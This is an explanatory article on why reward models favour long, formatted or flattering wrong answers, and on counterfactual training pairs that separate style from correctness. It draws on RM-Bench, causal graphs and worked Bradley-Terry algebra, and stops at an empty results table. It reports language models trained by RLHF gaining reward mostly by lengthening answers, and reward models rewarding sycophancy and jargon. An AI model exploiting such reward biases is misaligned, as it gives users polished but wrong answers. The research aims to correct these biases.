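# Counterfactual training pairs that separate formatting from correctness in reward models

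## How reward models come to favour well-formatted wrong answers

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a numerical score, meant to reflect how good people would find the answer. Language model developers use these scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to write more high-scoring answers. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes several answers to one prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Either way, users see more of whatever raises the score, whether or not it makes the answers better.

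Reward models' bias towards style is well documented. Style is how an answer presents its content, including its length, lists, bold type, headings, emojis and tone. Substance is what the answer says and whether that is correct, relevant and complete. Many reward models score a long, neatly formatted wrong answer above a short, plain, correct one.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels may come from paid annotators, votes on a website or another language model. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual construction, in which a developer copies a language model, gives the copy a final layer that outputs a single number, and trains it on the labelled pairs.

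The training rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the model scores answer A at $r_A$ and answer B at $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the chosen answer. The loss is near zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, 0.69 when the two scores are equal, and above 0.69 when the rejected answer scores higher. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 4.5 can be interpreted only relative to another score.

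*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using scores from the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The prompt concerns Schrödinger's cat. A correct one-sentence answer, which explains the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, scores 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the sentence false but lowers the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raises its score by 0.19, to 4.66. The correct answer therefore scores 0.18 lower than the padded false one, so its probability of being preferred is 1/(1 + e^0.18), or about 45.5%.

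### How a feature that accompanies good answers earns reward

The loss does not depend on why an annotator chose an answer, so a model can lower it by giving higher scores to any property that is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, such as length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three open preference datasets and found that the longer answer was the chosen one in 55.7% of pairs from WebGPT (long-form question answering, labelled by people), 59.6% of pairs from Stack Exchange (technical questions, labelled by upvotes) and 63.1% of pairs from RLCD (synthetic dialogues). *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar tilt towards structure such as lists: in a sample of the widely used Skywork preference data, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had structure.

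A toy calculation shows how the loss responds to an imbalance like this. Suppose a reward model can detect only which of two answers is longer, and adds a bonus *w* to the longer one's score. If the longer answer wins a fraction *q* of the pairs, the average loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability that the longer answer wins equals *q*, which means *w* = log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). For the Stack Exchange figure of 59.6%, *w* is about 0.39. If the model can also partly detect correctness, the length bonus remains unless correctness explains the whole imbalance. The model then prefers the longer answer whenever the shorter one leads on substance by less than the bonus.

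A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data without making an answer better. Length is difficult to deal with partly because it may be spurious on one prompt and useful on another, where a longer answer holds more information.

Singhal and colleagues tested real reward models on sets of eight answers to the same prompt and measured the correlation between length and score within each set. It averaged 0.72 for the WebGPT reward model, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. WebGPT had the mildest imbalance towards longer answers in its training data but the strongest correlation, so counting how often the longer answer wins does not tell a developer how strongly the trained model will depend on length. To find out why, they tracked the score gap on every training pair over several passes through the data. The gap stayed close to zero on most pairs, which suggests that the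 models learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, whether or not the model had ranked the pair correctly. Much of the models' learning seems to have come from a small group of easy, length-biased pairs.

The same researchers discarded pairs until the longer answer was preferred half the time at every length difference. The correlation fell to about zero on WebGPT and Stack Exchange but stayed at 0.62 on RLCD. Accuracy on unseen pairs dropped on all three datasets, and on WebGPT it fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance.

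The fault grows when a language model is trained to maximise the reward model's scores. In the WebGPT setting, average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the shift to longer answers accounted for 98% of the gain in reward. Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The language model trained on this formula won 56% of comparisons against its starting point, while the one trained on the learned reward won 58%. The judges were also language models, which the researchers note may favour longer answers, so the comparisons may overstate how well the formula did.

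### Measuring the defect

RewardBench, a benchmark by Lambert and colleagues, contains chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each with a verified better answer and a verified worse one. A reward model gets an item right when it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

A high score on RewardBench does not rule out a dependence on style. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on the benchmark as close to saturation and notes that in its mathematics items, the better answer often puts its final result in a box and the worse answer does not. A model could pass some of these items by detecting the box.

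Liu and colleagues designed RM-Bench to separate a reward model's ability to judge correctness from its ability to ignore style. For each prompt they obtained a correct and an incorrect answer, in most domains both from GPT-4o, so that the correct answer would not stand out by having a stronger model's style. In chat they inserted factual errors into correct answers, and in mathematics and code they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until it produced both a right and a wrong solution. They then used GPT-4o to produce three versions of every answer: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, bold and lists). Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt, which are divided into three splits.

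| Correct answer is | against concise wrong answer | against detailed wrong answer | against detailed, formatted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Style favours the correct answer on the Easy split, is matched on Normal, and favours the wrong answer on Hard. The lengths can differ greatly, as in the chat domain, where concise correct answers average 40 tokens and formatted wrong ones average 489. GPT-4o made the concise answers by summarising longer ones, so they also omit some content, and the Hard split partly measures this loss of completeness along with the change of style. A useful reward model should still score the wrong answer lower.

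Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) report a clear example of this bias in *Patterning in Practice*. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight language model from Google, on the Skywork preference data (about 77,000 pairs). This model was the baseline for an attempt to reduce the bias by reweighting the same pairs. Averaged over five training runs, it picked the correct answer 87.6% of the time on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, where style favours the wrong answer. The Hard score is below the 50% expected by chance, and its standard deviation between runs was only 1.2 points, so the result was not an accident of one run.

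The same model does well on a general test. It scores 77.4% on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), where it usually has to pick the one correct answer from four and guessing scores 25%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a larger related model, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, scores 94.3% on the original RewardBench but 42.1% on RM-Bench Hard.

The average of 42.4% hides two different problems. On chat prompts the Gemma 2 9B model scores 73.2% on Normal and 29.9% on Hard: it can usually detect the factual error when the styles match, and style then swamps what it detects. On code it scores 52.2% on Normal and 29.1% on Hard. Here the model can hardly tell working code from broken code even with style held equal, so style decides almost by default. Had the rewriting changed nothing except style, a model that ignored style would score the same on all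 three splits, and so the Normal score is a rough guide to how far the Hard score can rise from removing the style bias alone. For chat that leaves more than 40 points to win. For code it would bring the model up to guessing, and anything further has to come from better detection of bugs. (Prompts that call for a refusal pull the average up, with 96.9% on Hard.)

A high Hard score by itself is also weak evidence of robustness. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, including a chat model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, which scored 57.5% on Easy, 67.6% on Normal and 69.4% on Hard. Its bias runs the other way, towards brevity, but judged by its Hard score alone it would look like one of the most robust models in the table.

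Newer reward models show less of this defect. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a series of models trained on 26 million pairs that human annotators and language models selected and relabelled together. The version built on Llama-3.1-8B scores 97.0%, 95.0% and 86.5% on the three splits. The version built on Qwen3-8B with the same data scores 91.9%, 85.7% and 70.1%, which still leaves a 22-point gap between Easy and Hard. Curation on that scale works, but how well depends on the starting model. It is also very expensive, and Wang and colleagues' main objection to it is the expense of good preference data.

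### The remedy: pairs in which style and correctness disagree

Developers can write the comparisons that the training data lack. For example, the prompt might be "Does water boil at a higher or a lower temperature on a mountain top than at sea level?" One answer is wrong but has a heading, the words "higher temperature" in bold and a bulleted list of three reasons. The other says only "Lower, because the air pressure is lower." The developer labels the plain answer as chosen and the formatted one as rejected, then adds the pair to the training set. Suppose the reward model initially scores the formatted answer one point higher. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the plain answer a 27% chance of being preferred. The size of the loss gradient on the score gap is one minus that probability, so it is 0.73 for this pair, compared with 0.12 for a pair that the model already ranks correctly by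 two points.

A developer makes a counterfactual pair by altering one property of an existing answer while trying to keep the rest fixed. The developer can add the favoured style to a worse answer or remove it from a better one, and in both cases labels the answer with the better content as preferred.

In the earlier toy model, the longer answer wins about 60 of 100 Stack Exchange pairs. Adding 19 pairs in which the longer answer loses stops length from predicting the label, so the best length bonus is zero. Adding 40 turns the bonus into a penalty. The debiased model may then overcorrect, penalising a style more than people do. *One Bias After Another* (2026) shows that this risk is real, since an older reward model rewards verbosity while state-of-the-art ones can penalise it. The paper's standard is sensible because it lets length matter, as long as verbosity alone never lifts an incorrect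 answer over a correct one.

Whether such pairs are worth making depends on how much sensitivity to substance they restore and whether the gain extends to held-out styles, which appear in the test but in none of the added pairs. A model can raise its Hard score by learning to penalise headings, as SOLAR's numbers suggest, without getting better at finding errors in the answers. RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, so it cannot show what happens with emojis or a flattering tone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the gain will extend to other styles, because reward models typically rely on several correlated spurious features at once, and correcting one can shift the pressure of later training towards the others.

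## Treating style as a nuisance variable

The case for counterfactual pairs rests on the claim that formatting does not make an answer better, even though formatted answers win more comparisons. Researchers represent causal claims like this one with causal graphs, in which an arrow from variable X to variable Y means that changing X would change Y.

The simplest causal graph for reward models has four variables: the prompt, the answer's substance, its style, and the true reward, which is how good the answer is regardless of the score a model gives it. The prompt and the substance affect the true reward, but the style does not. Style and substance are still correlated in the training data because something outside the graph affects both. For example, stronger language models tend to be correct more often and to format their answers more neatly. Formatted answers then win more comparisons even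 if no annotator chose them for their formatting. In this graph, style is a nuisance variable, which affects the reward model's input but should not affect the score.

### Three ways to draw the graph

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, draw a graph for their training method, Crome. The prompt influences a hidden variable for what the answer is meant to do. That variable, together with unobserved tendencies of the language model such as verbosity, produces the text. The text has causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious attributes, such as length and politeness. The true reward is a function of the prompt and the causal attributes alone:

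$$R^* = f(Q, C(A))$$

where Q is the prompt, A the answer and C(A) its causal attributes. Once those are fixed, the spurious attributes carry no further information about the reward.

Crome assumes that spurious attributes are unknown and far more numerous than causal ones, so the developer does not have to list them. Instead, a language model names the causal attributes, and the added pairs alter only those. Srivastava and colleagues distinguish the two groups by their stability. Repeating the process with a different answer generator or labeller should preserve the link between causal attributes and reward, but might change the correlations with spurious attributes.

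Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, use a narrower graph. The prompt affects content and length, which together produce the text, and the text determines the score. Content and length may also affect each other, since longer answers usually say more. The score should change when content changes but hardly change when only length does. Length is easy to measure, so the researchers can sort answers into five bins, from "very short" (up to 41 tokens) to "very long" (above 377), and treat answers in the same bin as equally long. The graph has no variable for formatting or tone. Two answers count as having the same content if they convey the same meaning, however they are structured.

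*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024; a different group from the one behind RM-Bench) separates features of a pair of answers by whether they depend on the prompt. The "contextual signal" is whatever makes one answer serve the prompt better than the other. The "artifact" depends only on the two answers, and examples include length, bold type and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:". The question is then whether the artifact causally affects the preference label.

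One practical test is to keep the two answers, replace the prompt with an unrelated one, and see whether the reward model still prefers one of them. Neither answer is relevant to the new prompt, so a remaining preference points to an artifact. The test doesn't perfectly separate style from substance, though, because a claim like "the Moon is larger than the Earth" is false under every prompt, and a preference against it would also remain.

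The causal graph a developer chooses affects which pairs they make. Kim's graph leads them to rewrite an answer at another length, Crome's to edit the substance, and RRM's to reuse existing answers under the wrong prompts. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also separates causal from non-causal factors, and attributes the fault to a direct arrow from the non-causal factors to the learned score. It requires that the score not respond to those factors, which is a form of counterfactual invariance.

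### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked on text classifiers before reward models became a common subject of study. Let Z be a variable that should not influence predictions, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed had Z been set to the value z with all else left the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

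$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z, z'$$

with exceptions allowed only on a set of cases of probability zero. For a reward model, take one answer written with headings and bold type, and the same answer written as plain prose. An invariant model gives both the same score.

The definition applies to each answer separately and does not require formatted and unformatted answers to have equal average scores. If formatted answers are more often correct, an invariant reward model will still score them higher on average because it rewards correctness. Forcing the averages to be equal would remove some information about substance from the scores. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their own training method, which uses penalties instead of rewritten texts. The method assumes that the part of the text unaffected by the nuisance variable is also statistically independent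 of it, and it discards more information than necessary when a common cause links the two. Preference data probably violate this assumption, since the strength of the language model that writes the answers affects both correctness and layout.

Ordinary data cannot confirm that a model is invariant to style, because each answer exists in only one version. In medicine this problem is permanent, since a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. With text, however, a language model can rewrite the answer at another length or without its headings. Kim and colleagues justify their method on these grounds, setting the length through an instruction and keeping the content of the original answer. The rewrite only approximates the ideal counterfactual, in which only one property changes.

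Invariance matters because the link between style and correctness can differ between a reward model's training data and the answers it later scores. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain causal assumptions, the invariant predictor that is best on the training data is also the best invariant predictor after such a change. They also trained a classifier without an invariance constraint to predict whether readers would find an Amazon clothing review helpful, using data arranged so that "positive review" and "helpful" agreed in only 30% of cases. Its accuracy fell steeply as that share rose in the test data, and at 80% it was worse than chance. Going from RM-Bench Easy to RM-Bench Hard is the same kind of change, with formatting in the place of sentiment.

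The way people select training data can also introduce the link. Both the RRM experiments and the length experiments by Kim and colleagues used a collection of about 700,000 pairs. Its compilers had deleted pairs whose answers received similar ratings, reasoning that their labels were more likely to be wrong. The filter is sensible, but if the ratings reward style as well as substance, it also removes some of the pairs that could distinguish the two. Near-equal ratings will then often come from pairs in which one answer has better substance and the other has better style.

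### What the data can and cannot identify

Two coefficients are enough to show the problem and the effect of the added pairs. Let the reward model's score be

$$\text{score} = a\,C + b\,F$$

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and F is 1 for a formatted answer and 0 for a plain one. The coefficient *a* is the model's sensitivity to substance, and *b* is its style preference.

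In aligned pairs, the correct answer is formatted and the wrong one is plain. Annotators prefer the correct answer in 90% of these pairs. The score gap in each pair is *a* + *b*, and the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when this gap gives the correct answer a 0.9 probability of being preferred, so *a* + *b* = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.

The data determine only the sum of the two coefficients, *a* + *b* = 2.20. A model that scores only correctness (*a* = 2.20, *b* = 0) has exactly the same loss as one that scores only formatting (*a* = 0, *b* = 2.20), and so does every combination in between. A million more aligned pairs would pin down the sum very precisely but would not show how it divides between the two coefficients. More generally, Liu and colleagues state in *RRM* that when the contextual signal and the artifact are perfectly correlated, no amount of ordinary preference data can show whether the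 artifact affects the label. Which solution a real network reaches depends on other things, probably including which feature it learns first, and headings are easier to detect than errors.

To separate the coefficients, the data must include opposed pairs, in which the correct answer is plain and the wrong one is formatted. The score gap there is *a* − *b*. Suppose the original data contain 100 opposed pairs and annotators preferred the correct answer in 40 of them. Then *a* − *b* = ln(40/60) = −0.41. Combining the two equations gives

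$$a = \frac{2.20 - 0.41}{2} = 0.90, \qquad b = \frac{2.20 + 0.41}{2} = 1.30$$

Formatting now counts for more than correctness, and a formatted wrong answer beats a plain correct one 60% of the time.

Next the developer writes extra opposed pairs and labels the correct answer as preferred in each. With 100 added, the correct answer is preferred in 140 of 200 opposed pairs, or 70%. The gap *a* − *b* rises to ln(70/30) = 0.85, while the aligned pairs keep the sum at 2.20. The other rows are calculated the same way.

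| Opposed pairs added | Correct answer wins, opposed pairs | *a* | *b* | Correct answer wins when styles match | Formatted answer beats an equally correct plain one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.90 | 1.30 | 71% | 79% |
| 100 | 70% | 1.52 | 0.67 | 82% | 66% |
| 300 | 85% | 1.97 | 0.23 | 88% | 56% |
| 500 | 90% | 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 800 | 93% | 2.42 | −0.22 | 92% | 44% |

With 500 added pairs, the correct answer wins 90% of the time in both kinds of pair, so formatting no longer helps predict the label, and the style preference is zero. With 800, the preference is negative, and the model picks the plain version of two equally correct answers 56% of the time. If people are indifferent between the two versions, the model has overcorrected.

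The sensitivity to substance, *a*, rises from 0.90 to 2.20 as the style preference, *b*, falls to zero. In this model, the aligned pairs fix the sum of the two coefficients, so *a* must rise by the same amount that *b* falls.

The ranking changes long before *b* reaches zero. With 20 added pairs, the correct answer wins 60 of 120 opposed pairs, both coefficients equal 1.10, and the two answers tie. With 21, the plain correct answer scores higher. A benchmark that counts only which answer scores higher would record a jump from 0% to 100% on opposed pairs, although *a* had risen only from 0.90 to 1.10. Kim and colleagues set a formal goal similar to this weaker condition, that the largest effect of length should not exceed the smallest effect of content. In the example, that means keeping *b* below *a*, which takes far fewer pairs than complete invariance.

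### Lowering the style preference and raising the sensitivity to substance

The example is easier than the real task because it gives the model the value of C. A real reward model must infer from the text whether an answer is correct, and sometimes it cannot. The Gemma reward model, for example, scored near chance on code.

Suppose a model cannot detect correctness, so its score is just *b*·F, and it is trained on 100 aligned pairs and 100 opposed pairs with the same labels as before. The formatted answer wins 90 of the aligned pairs and 60 of the opposed ones, or 150 of 200, so *b* = ln(150/50) = 1.10. Adding 100 opposed pairs labelled for the correct answer lowers *b* to zero, and adding 500 instead lowers it to −1.30. With a negative *b*, the model scores plain text above formatted text regardless of content. It therefore gets every opposed pair right and every aligned pair wrong, and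 it can only guess when the styles match.

Most models lie somewhere between these extremes. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation of the middle case. A hidden variable affects both the quality of an answer's content and its length, and the human preference depends on content alone. The reward model is given the exact length but only a noisy measurement of quality. Ordinary regression then gives length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect is zero, because length provides information about quality that the noisy measurement misses.

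The regression formula for this kind of setup shows two ways to remove the bias. Scale quality and length to have variance 1, let ρ be the correlation between them, let τ² be the variance of the measurement noise, and let the preference be twice the quality plus random error, as in the simulation. The weights on length and on measured quality are

$$w_{\text{length}} = \frac{2\rho\tau^2}{1+\tau^2-\rho^2}, \qquad w_{\text{quality}} = \frac{2(1-\rho^2)}{1+\tau^2-\rho^2}$$

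The length weight is zero if either the correlation or the noise is zero. With a correlation of 0.6 and a noise variance of 0.5, the length weight is 0.53 and the quality weight is 1.12. Breaking the correlation removes the length weight and raises the quality weight to 1.33. Removing the noise also removes the length weight, but raises the quality weight to 2. Style-altered pairs mainly break the correlation, which removes a misleading clue and makes the model rely more on what it can already detect. Getting it to detect more requires something else, such as training examples that contain the errors it misses.

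A fall in style bias does not by itself show that a reward model has become better at judging substance. In *RRM*, Liu and colleagues trained a robust reward model with extra pairs that reuse answers from other prompts. Its accuracy rose from 51.54% to 65.57% on the harder chat items in RewardBench, but fell from 94.58% to 90.62% on the reasoning items, which cover mathematics and code. They suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain a smaller gain there but not a loss. The original model may also have ranked some answers correctly because of their format, such as the boxed results in the mathematics items. Part of the loss would then reflect less dependence on style, but the two category scores are not enough to tell whether this happened.

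Developers can estimate a reward model's sensitivity to style (*b*) from pairs with equal substance and different style, and its sensitivity to substance (*a*) from pairs with matched style and different substance. Reporting both before and after adding counterfactual pairs to the training data shows whether *a*, *b* or both changed.

### A second style

Suppose some answers also contain emojis, which have their own coefficient *g*. If each emoji pair has two equally correct, equally formatted answers, and annotators choose the one with emojis 70% of the time, then *g* = ln(70/30) = 0.85. Adding 500 opposed pairs about formatting reduces *b* from 1.30 to zero but leaves *g* at 0.85, because those pairs contain no information about emojis.

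If the emoji pairs also differ in correctness, they share the coefficient *a* with the formatting pairs. Suppose there are 100 aligned and 100 opposed emoji pairs, with the same 90% and 40% results as for formatting, and the same number of original formatting pairs. Before any additions, *g* is 1.30. After adding the 500 opposed formatting pairs, fitting all the pairs together gives *a* = 1.80, *b* = −0.26 and *g* = 1.90. The emoji coefficient rises because the added pairs increase *a*, and a larger *g* is then needed to account for the 60 emoji pairs in which annotators chose the wrong answer. This is a small example of the shift in pressure from one spurious feature to another that *Reward Bias Substitution* warns about. A correct answer without emojis still beats a wrong one with them slightly more often than before, 48% of the time instead of 40%, entirely because *a* is larger.

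So any improvement on a style that the added pairs do not contain has to come from something the network shares between styles. This could be, for example, a better measure of correctness, or a single internal feature that responds to any polished appearance, whether from headings, bold type or emojis. If the network scores answers partly through such a feature, training against headings will also weaken the preference for emojis, but it will not if the network has separate features for each style. Only tests on held-out styles can show which is true of a given model, because the algebra does not determine it.

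### When formatting is part of quality

The graphs all assume that a developer can say which properties are style. That is hard for code blocks, tables and numbered steps. A table can make ten figures easier to compare, and numbered steps help a reader who is halfway through a repair find their place again. Indentation is part of Python's syntax, so stripping the layout from a code answer can break the program.

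In Crome's worked example, the prompt asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The language model that names the causal attributes lists accuracy with a weight of 0.30, completeness 0.25, clarity 0.20, format 0.15 and conciseness 0.10. One altered answer runs the table's contents together as ordinary text. This counts as a degradation, so the reward model learns to prefer the answer with the table. Srivastava and colleagues also give length and formatting as standard examples of spurious attributes, which is compatible with this example because the prompt asked for a table. Formatting can therefore be causal for one prompt and spurious for another. RRM's division handles this better than the length graph does, since a requested table helps an answer serve its prompt and so belongs to the contextual signal.

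Veitch and colleagues formalize this difficulty by dividing a text into three parts: one that the nuisance variable does not influence, one that it influences but that has no effect on the label, and one that it influences and that does affect the label. As an example of the third part, they describe an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm must ignore the extra detail, even if that detail is useful wherever the predictor is used. They prove that the invariant predictor is therefore not always the most robust one. It is the most robust when the association is purely spurious, meaning that the part of the text the nuisance variable does not influence would be enough to predict the label if the accidental association were removed. A reward model made fully invariant to numbered steps would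 give no credit when those steps make the repair instructions easier to follow.

A change of style can also alter the content. In Crome's graph, influence may run both ways, so making an answer clearer can make it longer, and paraphrasing it can change what it claims. Kim and colleagues describe natural answers as lying on a surface along which length and content change together, so lengthening an answer in the usual way also adds to what it says. Changing length while holding content fixed means moving off that surface, to answers that people and language models rarely write. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes length and content can be cleanly separated. Crome's supporting theorem similarly assumes that editing a causal attribute leaves the spurious ones unchanged. Developers can mislabel training pairs when a style edit also changes the content. If removing the bullet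 points from a correct answer also removes a necessary condition, labelling the two versions as equivalent teaches the reward model to ignore the omission.

The remaining assumption is that people do not want the formatting for its own sake. Comparisons in ordinary preference data cannot test this, for the reason given above. The tilt towards structured answers in the Skywork sample might mean that annotators like structure or that the structured answers were better. Kim and colleagues cite earlier findings that annotators often prefer the longer answer even when the content is the same. They treat this as a bias, which is a judgement about what ought to count. The stability criterion in Crome's graph does not settle the question either, because if most people like lists, that preference will survive a change of labeller and list formatting would qualify as a cause of quality.

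The style preference that people show when substance is equal is a more defensible target for *b* than zero. Measuring it requires annotators to compare versions of an answer that differ only in presentation. If they choose the formatted version 55% of the time, the matching coefficient is ln(55/45) = 0.20, which takes about 320 added pairs to reach in the worked example. Adding 500 would bring *b* to zero, and the model would then favour formatting less than people do. The right target will also differ between prompts. When a request calls for a table, annotators would choose the table nearly every time, so added pairs that penalise tables should leave such prompts out.

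## Pairs in which the worse answer gets the favoured style

The most direct way to make a counterfactual pair is to take an existing preference pair and rewrite the rejected answer in a style the reward model overrates. The label stays the same, so training pushes the score of the plain chosen answer above that of the more polished rejected one. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this on five styles. They also measured how much people like each style when the content is the same, so their results show where the pairs corrected a bias and where they overcorrected.

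The styles are length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones). For a question about the health benefits of exercise, the structured version turns a sentence about the heart, bones and mood into a numbered list, and the jargon version replaces "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis". Vagueness is unusual among these styles because it also changes the substance. The specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague one is less complete, claiming only that exercise helps with weight and supports health.

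### Skew and miscalibration

The study began with 100 questions per style. For length, structure and jargon, the researchers took single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two language models. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they took 78 questions about language-processing research from an existing dataset and generated 22 similar ones, because research questions call for specific answers. GPT-4o wrote two versions of an answer to each question, one with more of the style and one with less, using a double rewrite that limits accidental changes.

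For pair *i*, let $m_i$ be 1 if the reward model scores the version with more of the style higher, and 0 otherwise. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most people prefer that version, and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs,

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{human skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Skew is how often the model picks the styled version, and miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority disagree. A model can match people on skew and still be badly miscalibrated. Suppose people choose the styled version in the first five of ten pairs and the model chooses it in the last five. Both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair, so miscalibration is 100%. The ideal skew in this scheme is the human skew, which may be far from 50%.

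Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie, and the majority decided. Paid online workers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the pairs for four of the styles. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expert knowledge. They had designed the vague rewrites and could probably recognise them, which may have made their verdicts harsher and more uniform than outsiders' would have been.

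The three judges agreed no more than chance would predict on length and sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, leaving out ties and three-way splits. Three people tossing coins between the two answers would average 75% on this measure. The judges averaged 72% on length, 74% on sycophancy, 77% on jargon, 81% on structure and 86% on vagueness. The majority vote on a single length or sycophancy pair is therefore weak evidence of which answer people in general would prefer, and a reward model may often disagree with it and still be right. The human skew is steadier because it averages over 85 to 98 pairs per style.

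### What people and reward models preferred

The researchers tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, trained on the Skywork preference data. On average, the models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs. People preferred the structured version about equally often, so the high rate alone is not evidence of a severe bias. Structure had the lowest miscalibration of the five styles, at 12.6%.

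The models picked the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They picked the vague version about 61% of the time, and miscalibration exceeded 50% for both vagueness and jargon. They picked the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. Across all five styles, miscalibration averaged 39.4%, and model skew and human skew differed by an average of 20.5 percentage points.

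Language models are a poor substitute for people in this measurement. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version over the other roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who used these models to estimate how much flattery people want would set the target far too high.

The training data are also a poor guide. In the controlled comparisons, people chose the structured version about 90% of the time and the jargon version only 21% of the time, which suggests that jargon is the bigger problem. In the sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, structured answers had a 65.5% win rate, and answers with jargon won 54.4% of the pairs in which only one had jargon. A developer relying on that sample would treat lists as the main problem and jargon as nearly harmless. In ordinary pairs, answers with technical vocabulary may also show better knowledge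 of the subject, and annotators may reward that knowledge despite the vocabulary. Different people judged the two sets of pairs, on different questions, so some of the discrepancy may have other causes.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also expressed each style as a number, such as the token count for length or a yes-or-no flag for lists, and took the difference between the two answers in each rewritten pair. Averaged over the five styles, the correlation between this difference and the preference labels was −0.12 for human labels and +0.36 for the labels of a strong reward model. The reward model favoured the added features, while people on the whole mildly disliked them, though they liked structure.

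### Building the training pairs

The recipe has five steps.

1. Label both answers in each Skywork pair for the style. GPT-4o does this for structure, jargon and vagueness. For sycophancy, a text pattern looks for exclamations such as "Great question!", and for length a token count is enough.
2. Select the pairs in which neither answer shows the style.
3. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the style. The chosen answer stays as it was and remains the preferred one.
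4. Mix in some natural data. The structure and jargon sets each contain 750 rewritten pairs and 250 pairs from Chatbot Arena, sampled so that the style appears about as often as in the original training data. The length and vagueness sets contain 1,000 rewritten pairs each and the sycophancy set 500, with no natural pairs.
5. Fine-tune the existing reward model on this small set for three passes. The researchers used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and cut inputs off at 512 tokens.

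Two details matter for replication. The labelling rule for length counts the longer answer in a pair as having the style. Almost no pair therefore passes the test in step 2, and it is unclear how the researchers selected length pairs. The 512-token limit could also cut off much of the padding in long answers, which would weaken the pairs meant to teach the model to ignore padding.

Giving the rejected answer the favoured style makes a pair harder and therefore more informative. Suppose a reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and a list adds 0.8 points to any answer. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the chosen answer a 73% chance of being preferred before the rejected answer is rewritten as a list and 55% after. The size of the loss gradient on the score gap rises from 0.27 to 0.45, so the rewritten pair changes the model more than the original. Training can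 lower the loss by shrinking the bonus for lists or by giving more weight to whatever makes the chosen answer better.

The rejected answer counts as worse only because an annotator or a labelling model preferred the other one, and nobody checked whether it contains an error. Many rejected answers are probably correct but less helpful, and some must have been rejected by mistake, which the rewritten pair then repeats. A pair with a formatted false answer and an unformatted true one, like the earlier example about boiling water, teaches a model something about correctness. Pairs from this recipe teach it to keep its existing ranking of two answers when the format of one changes, which is useful but gives it no new examples of errors to detect.

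### Large gains on jargon and vagueness, losses on lists and sycophancy

Fine-tuning reduced mean miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5% and the mean distance from the human skew from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Average RewardBench scores stayed about the same. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Style | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
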